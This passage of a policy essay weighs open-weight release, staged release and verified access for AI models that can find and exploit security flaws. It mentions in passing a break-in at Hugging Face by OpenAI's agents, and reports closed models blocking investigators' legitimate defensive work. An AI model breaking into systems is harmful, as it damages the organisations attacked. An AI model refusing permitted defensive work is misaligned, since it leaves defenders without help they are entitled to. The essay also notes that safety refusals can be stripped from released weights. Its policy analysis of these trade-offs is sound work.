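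Waiting has another drawback that he gives less weight. A ban after the first incident would apply to future models, but the model used in the incident, and any better one published before the ban, would stay in circulation. Society could probably live with that if the first incident were a wave of break-ins, but it would be much worse if the model could also help with a serious biological attack.

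### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed. Tse and colleagues describe it in their framework for open-weight models. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first.

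Two weeks is longer than the three days between GLM-5.2's release to subscribers and the publication of its weights. Maintainers can fix a few urgent flaws in two weeks, but they normally get 90 days.

Z.AI also planned to use the delay to strengthen the model's safety controls. That probably helps less than the partners' head start, because attackers can strip any refusals Z.AI adds to the weights. The head start would help more if it lasted several months, but a long delay is hard for a company whose rivals publish sooner, and it prevents little if a rival has already published an equally good model.

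### What closed safeguards cost defenders

The signatories of the July letter could cite the example of Hugging Face. Its investigators were working on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and they switched to open-weight models when Claude Opus and Fable blocked that work.

Defenders also switch models, and for Hugging Face an open model was good enough. A blocked request harms a defender most during an incident, when every hour gives the intruder more time. An attacker preparing a break-in can usually take a day to look for another model. Closed safeguards can therefore slow a defender more than an attacker, even if they block the same share of both sides' requests.

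Verified access could solve this problem for large organisations that apply in advance. If Hugging Face had already been approved to use a less restricted model, such as Mythos 5, the investigators could probably have done the same work with a stronger model. Verified access is less likely to help a hospital or a small software company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night and has never heard of the scheme. Passing one check may not be enough, either. The account used for *Beyond Success Rate* passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification, but OpenAI reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, for a higher tier.

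Verified users also depend on the provider. During the Fable 5 suspension, a security team that relied only on Mythos 5 would have had no replacement if someone had attacked its systems. An investigation may also involve passwords, customer records and stolen files that a company doesn't want to send to anyone else, especially if the intruder was an AI company's own system, as at Hugging Face.

Verified access is most valuable for abilities that no open model has, because it gives them to some defenders without giving them to every attacker. Once an open model is good enough, restricting the closed one to verified users does little to stop attackers, and defenders without approval can use the open model too. A security team can prepare for both situations by getting approved for a closed model and keeping a tested copy of an open one. At the rental prices assumed here, running GLM-5.2 through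 a two-week incident would cost about $8,000 to $24,000, which many companies could afford but a small charity probably could not.
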